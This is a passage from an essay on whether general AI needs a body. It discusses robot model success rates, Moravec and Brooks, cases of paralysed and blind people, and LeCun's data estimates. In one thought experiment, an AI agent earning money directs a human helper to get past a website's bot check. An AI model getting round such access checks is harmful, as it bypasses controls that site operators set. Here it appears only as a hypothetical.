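| **Handling a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand** | Gemini Robotics 2 | 40% | – |
| **Closing the lid of a toolbox** | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% | 0% |
| **Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table** | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% | 29% |
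| **Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan** | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% | 0% |

The new model also sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. About one mistake in every 25 attempts could be too many for a factory. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the model made or how long they took.

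Moravec was therefore right about which abilities would be harder for machines. Language models excel at mathematics, while one of the best robot models fails in almost half of its attempts to sweep up rubbish. But robots are improving fast. The success rate on one task rose from 0% to 93% between one model and the next, so that task was not fundamentally impossible for robots.

Moravec's explanation is less convincing. HLRnet's *Moravec's paradox* states that reasoning needs very little computation, while perception and movement need an enormous amount. This fitted the chess and checkers programs of the 1980s better than it fits today's models. Training a leading language model takes vast amounts of computation, whereas one version of Gemini Robotics 2 can run on the robot itself.

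A shortage of data may explain more of the gap. Lin and colleagues note that robot datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than web collections of text and images. People have written down a great deal of their reasoning but have rarely recorded their finger movements during tasks such as closing a ziplock bag. If this is the main reason, robots should keep catching up as companies collect more recordings. If robots trained on as much data as language models were still clumsy, that would be better evidence for Moravec's view that movement is harder in itself.

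Brooks agreed with Moravec about what was hard, and the robots' record supports them both on that point. But his proposal about what to build first looks weaker, because developing reasoning and language in machines did not require first building ones that could get around like insects. Robots have also improved by starting from models already trained on text and pictures. Lin and colleagues conclude that progress towards general-purpose robots is closely tied to progress in such models, which is nearly the reverse of what Brooks expected.

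Gemini Robotics 2 has the kind of central planner that Brooks left out of his robots. One model monitors the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, while another controls the arms and legs.

Brooks's approach might still work, since it has received only a small fraction of the money and computation that companies have spent on language models. Moravec expected the two approaches to be combined eventually, with more than half of the progress coming from the one that started with sensing and movement. They are now being combined, but most of the progress has come from models that started with text and pictures.

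## Whether conclusions about people carry over to machines

Much of the recent progress in robotics has come from models that first learned from text and pictures, so a machine can apparently learn a great deal before it gets a body. The argument from congenital paralysis uses evidence about people to support a similar conclusion. In its shortest form, the argument is that people paralysed from birth are intelligent, so an AI needs no body. This follows only with a further premise about how machines resemble people, and most objections are to that premise.

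### From one kind of mind to another

Machine intelligence cannot always do without what human intelligence can do without, although the usual premise is that it can. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million words by the age of four, and suggests that the real number is probably no more than a tenth of that. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is at least 300,000 times as much language as the child heard. Children learn to talk without hearing trillions of words, but nobody has built a language model as good as V4 without training it on trillions. Action might likewise be something that a child can do without but a machine can't.

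Machines may also be able to do without things that people need, and Chalmers takes roughly this view of the senses. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that general intelligence does require embodiment, partly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. Ma and Narayanan reply that we can't infer a requirement just because all existing examples are living organisms. Those examples are also all made of cells, but few people conclude that a machine would need cells.

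A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on the premise. If even one person reasons normally without ever having handled objects, then handling objects is not necessary for general intelligence. Anyone who thinks a machine has to handle objects then needs a reason specific to machines. But this version doesn't show that any machine we know how to build will become intelligent without a body.

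### The inherited brain

One such reason, offered by Collins, is that Madeleine inherited a brain that evolved in a species that walked and used tools. A paralysed child may start life with knowledge, or ways of learning, that evolution produced only because her ancestors moved. In that case, her intelligence still required her ancestors to act.

One reply is that a genome can't hold much knowledge. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes up about 800 megabytes. Much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The larger of DeepSeek's V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up about 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. A child therefore can't have inherited a detailed record of how cups, doors and staircases behave.

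A short piece of information can be very useful and very hard to find. A safe's combination may be only six digits long, yet a thief could spend weeks looking for it. Evolution may have found a few short rules, such as expecting objects to go on existing or paying attention to things that move together. Although the genome is too small to hold an encyclopedic store of knowledge, its 800 megabytes could easily hold these rules, and they might be what lets a child learn so much from so few words.

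A better reply is that a machine could get its head start from something other than evolution. Paolo and colleagues, who think AI needs embodiment, propose building agents on top of language models, which they compare to newborns having built-in expectations about the world. If the comparison is fair, text written by people with bodies can give a machine some of what evolution gave the child. Nobody knows how much, because there is no full list of what the child inherits.

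Collins is right that a paralysed child doesn't start from nothing, so her success doesn't show that a machine starting from nothing could succeed without acting. But it doesn't follow from his objection that each machine has to act for itself, since the child didn't have to.

### What a paralysed child still has

A child with severe SMA can see, hear and feel someone pick her up, and she can get people to do things for her. Her body hardly moves, which is very different from having no body.

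According to a description of their article by USC Chan, the University of Southern California's division of occupational science, Kadambi, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and others think AI lacks something like the body's regulation of its own internal state. They suggest that a similar mechanism would make AI behave in safer and more considerate ways. Studying paralysed people can't test this idea, because a paralysed child still gets hungry, tired and short of breath like anyone else. Ma and Narayanan reply that staying alive is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that a program could have an equally difficult goal in a digital environment. That may be true, but no human case can confirm it, since every living person has a body to keep alive.

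The objection about the senses is strong against a model trained only on text. Text records what people with bodies saw and felt, and blind people have learned about light from such records, but they had other senses to help them. The objection is weaker against models that also learn from images.

A machine can more easily match a paralysed person's ability to get other people to do things. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that runs on a server, writes its own tools, uses the internet and has a cooperative human helper. The helper can answer questions and carry out direct instructions, such as getting past a website's check for bots, but all the ideas must come from the model. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell bits of software, compare what each earns, and make more of whatever sells best.

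This is much like how Winkelsas directed her mother in the laboratory. If we credit Winkelsas with the experiments she designed, it seems fair to credit the model with its plans. But Ma and Narayanan say only that the model could match its helper if someone built it optimally, and whether anyone can do so is part of the dispute.

The human evidence gives some support to the idea that a machine could be generally intelligent without a body of its own, as long as it can perceive things and get a response when it acts or asks. Nobody in these studies lived without any perception or interaction, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that a machine could be intelligent without them.

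### How much a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that text alone can't be enough for general intelligence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which gives a total of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. By his count, a typical language model had trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. On these figures, the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the model.

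The figure for the optic nerve was about ten times too high. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. The average for each type of cell was between 6 and 13 bits a second, which adds up to about 875,000 bits for the whole nerve. A human eye has about ten times as many of these cells, so two human eyes would send about 2.2 million bytes a second. The child's total is then:

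16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.2 million bytes ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

LeCun has since lowered his figure for visual data and raised his figure for text. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he uses one byte a second for each optic nerve fibre and a million fibres for each eye. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now says that all the text on the internet comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, and that a four-year-old has seen about the same amount of data.

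| | LeCun, 2024 | LeCun, 2026 | With Koch's rates and DeepSeek's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From both eyes, per second** | 20 MB | 2 MB | 2.2 MB |
| **Seen by age four** | 10<sup>15</sup> bytes | 10<sup>14</sup> bytes | 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes |
| **Text** | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes | 10<sup>14</sup> bytes | 6.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes |
| **Child's data compared with text** | 50 times as much | About the same | Twice as much |

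Even the corrected figure for the child is probably too high. Koch and colleagues treated each cell as independent, but neighbouring cells partly respond to the same things and the two eyes see nearly the same scene. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* suggests that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower.

In 2024 LeCun could say that the child simply had far more data. If, as the new figures suggest, she has about as much as the model, the difference has to be in what the data contains. LeCun says that video is repetitive but full of evidence about how the world works. That is plausible, but counting bytes doesn't show it. Fridman objected in the interview that language is already highly compressed. A sentence saying that the cat pushed a glass off the table takes fewer than a hundred bytes, whereas watching it happen takes several million.

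LeCun's calculation also provides no evidence that action matters. He attributes most of our knowledge to observation and interaction with the world, but the calculation counts only observation. A paralysed four-year-old with normal sight has as many fibres in her optic nerves as any other child and has been awake for about as long, so she gets about the same 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. Koch and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of information between scenes that moved as they would for a travelling animal and scenes in which an object moved past. If human eyes work the same way, a baby who lies still and watches her brother gets about as many bits a second as a baby who crawls after him.

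The 10<sup>14</sup> bytes a paralysed child receives may still be less useful than those received by a child who can move. If nobody moves her, she may spend hours looking at the ceiling, and she can't go and look behind the sofa. Testing this argument requires evidence like the studies of crawling, because a count of bytes doesn't measure the quality of her experience.

### What about a blind child?

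A child born blind gets none of this visual data. The nerve from each ear has only about 30,000 fibres. Even if each fibre carried ten times as much data as one from the eye, both ears together would supply only about 30% as much as two eyes. Touch supplies more, though probably not enough to make up the difference. Yet many people born blind reason and talk as well as anyone else, so general intelligence can't depend on receiving 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of visual data.

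LeCun could reply that a blind child learns about the physical world by picking things up, dropping them and feeling their weight. But a paralysed child can do very little of that, so he would have to say that a child needs either to see things or to handle them, and that either is enough.

Someone who lacked both would be the best test of that view. The closest case is Madeleine, the blind and severely disabled woman whose fluency Lenat cited against Dreyfus. She could hear and feel, so she had more to learn from than a text-only model does, but she must have had far less data about the physical world than LeCun's four-year-old. If the description of her is accurate, her case is a serious problem for his argument. But she is only one person, and a story retold by people on both sides of a debate is weaker evidence than a careful record of what she could do as a child.

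### Current views on AI and bodies

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires embodiment. One reason they give is that even abstract planning depends on physical details. For example, a robot can't plan a route without knowing whether it will fit under a doorway or whether the floor will hold its weight. Another is that language leaves too much out. They say that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually relies on people having eaten bananas of that colour. This is a good reason to think that the explanation depends on someone's experience of eating bananas, but it doesn't show that the AI needs that experience itself.

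They also argue that most discerning researchers won't believe a system has AGI until it has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in uncontrolled, real-world conditions. They may be right about researchers, but robot control is a poor test of intelligence. Benjamin Lou, the physicist with SMA, needs help with every daily task and would fail such a test if he had to do the tasks himself. If he could pass by directing a helper, a program could pass the same way.

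Paolo and colleagues object instead that language models stay fixed after training and don't care about the truth. They think an agent that had to keep itself going in a changing world would learn why accurate beliefs matter. They count digital surroundings as an environment. They therefore consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, because those systems pursue a goal and learn from users' reactions. They would also count a personal assistant that kept learning from its user as embodied in a symbolic world.

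LeCun wants to build world models, which he defines as systems that take the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predict the state that would result (Brown University, 2026). A machine with a good world model could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds such models from video and other data. Its models learn a simplified description of a scene that leaves out what they can't predict, rather than trying to predict every pixel. For example, if you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you know it will fall but not in which direction.

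Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, calls her goal "spatial intelligence", the ability to perceive and reason about three-dimensional space. According to Gamble, the first product of Li's company, World Labs, turns text, images or video into three-dimensional environments.

Neither approach requires a robot. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes babies in highchairs experimenting with gravity by throwing one toy after another to the floor. But he also points out that astronomers learned to predict the planets' movements without being able to move them. Like the astronomers, a paralysed baby can't move the objects she observes, but she can watch other people drop things.

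Ma and Narayanan go furthest in separating intelligence from bodies. They collected five published definitions of intelligence and argued that an agent with four capacities would satisfy all of them.

| Capacity | Why it needs grounding | How a program could have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation** | To count some situations as better than others | A person gives it a goal |
| **Prediction** | It doesn't | It learns patterns in text |
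| **Understanding causality** | To connect its actions with their effects | It uses tools and sees the results |
| **Learning from experience** | To tell which results were better | It improves by trial and error, as programs have at chess and Go |

The argument depends on the list being complete. One of the five definitions is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a program that can handle only websites may not meet it if the range must include physical places such as kitchens. Ma and Narayanan reply that a program needs to master only its own environment, but a program that meets this weaker requirement for intelligence is harder to describe as general.

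They also concede that AI will probably arise from embodiment first, because a realistic digital environment is hard to build. This is odd, since the program in their thought experiment uses the internet, which already exists.

Ma and Narayanan therefore disagree with Paolo and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want an agent that acts, gets feedback and learns from it, and both allow its surroundings to be digital. Ma and Narayanan call this grounding, while Paolo and colleagues call it embodiment. The real disagreement is over the stronger claim that the agent needs a physical body. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that human concepts are grounded in sensorimotor experience, but judges that this stronger claim goes beyond the evidence.

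### Does general AI include physical work?

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of general AI. Tan and Jaiswal define AGI as an autonomous machine whose general-purpose learning and reasoning at least match those of people "across diverse tasks and in a broad range of environments or situations". This definition doesn't mention dexterity, so a program that could learn any subject and design a bridge might satisfy it without being able to tighten a bolt. Tan and Jaiswal resist this reading, arguing that if we can leave out movement as a matter for robotics, we could also leave out vision and language, until only abstract reasoning remained.

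LeCun's definition is more demanding. He dislikes the word "general", because he thinks evolution made human intelligence very specialised, but he thinks people usually mean human-level AI when they say AGI. In LeCun and Manyika, he describes human-level AI as having "all the capabilities of humans". These include clearing a dinner table, so a machine would need a body, or at least control of one, to qualify.

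On LeCun's definition, then, general AI needs a body only because clearing a table requires one. The evidence from paralysis is relevant to a different question, whether a machine has to learn through a body in order to think well. A machine could satisfy LeCun's definition by learning without a body and controlling a robot only after it has learned.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that the notion of intelligence should not be tied to a particular kind of body, even though understanding human intelligence requires considering the body. That seems right for the question about thinking, but LeCun's definition is more useful for questions about the economy, such as whether AI could replace builders.

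### Which abilities should come first?

Some forecasters expect AI to match or exceed people at intellectual work before robots can do most physical work. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would have no body of its own, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over programming first and then AI research, and mass production of robots comes later.

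The other views suggest different orders, although their supporters don't always spell them out.

| View | What should come first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **General AI needs a physical body** | Capable robots, then broad reasoning | Broad, reliable reasoning in a system that never learned through a body |
| **General AI needs world models** | Predicting physical events, then everyday planning | Reliable everyday planning by a model trained only on text |
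| **General AI needs grounding but not a body** | Agents that act and get feedback, in a physical or digital world | Equally good causal reasoning in a system that never learned from feedback |
| **General AI will come before capable robots** | Intellectual work, then physical work | Intellectual work stalling until robots improve |

The order in which AI has gained abilities so far fits the last view best. AI reached the highest level in mathematics while robots still had difficulty using dustpans. This doesn't refute LeCun, who told Gamble that language models work well for mathematics and programming because reasoning in those fields is largely symbol manipulation. He expects them to keep failing at everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. The best models now answer nearly all of the easy questions in Kelly's exam correctly on a single try. This is some evidence against his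 prediction, but the models learned from images as well as text and are still inconsistent. Answering questions is also much easier than planning a day's work in somebody's kitchen.

If a machine can do original mathematics before any robot can reliably sweep a floor, then mathematics doesn't depend on being able to sweep. The reverse order wouldn't have shown that mathematics does depend on it, because one ability can come before another without being necessary for it. Most children crawl before they learn arithmetic, for example, but children who never crawl can learn arithmetic too.
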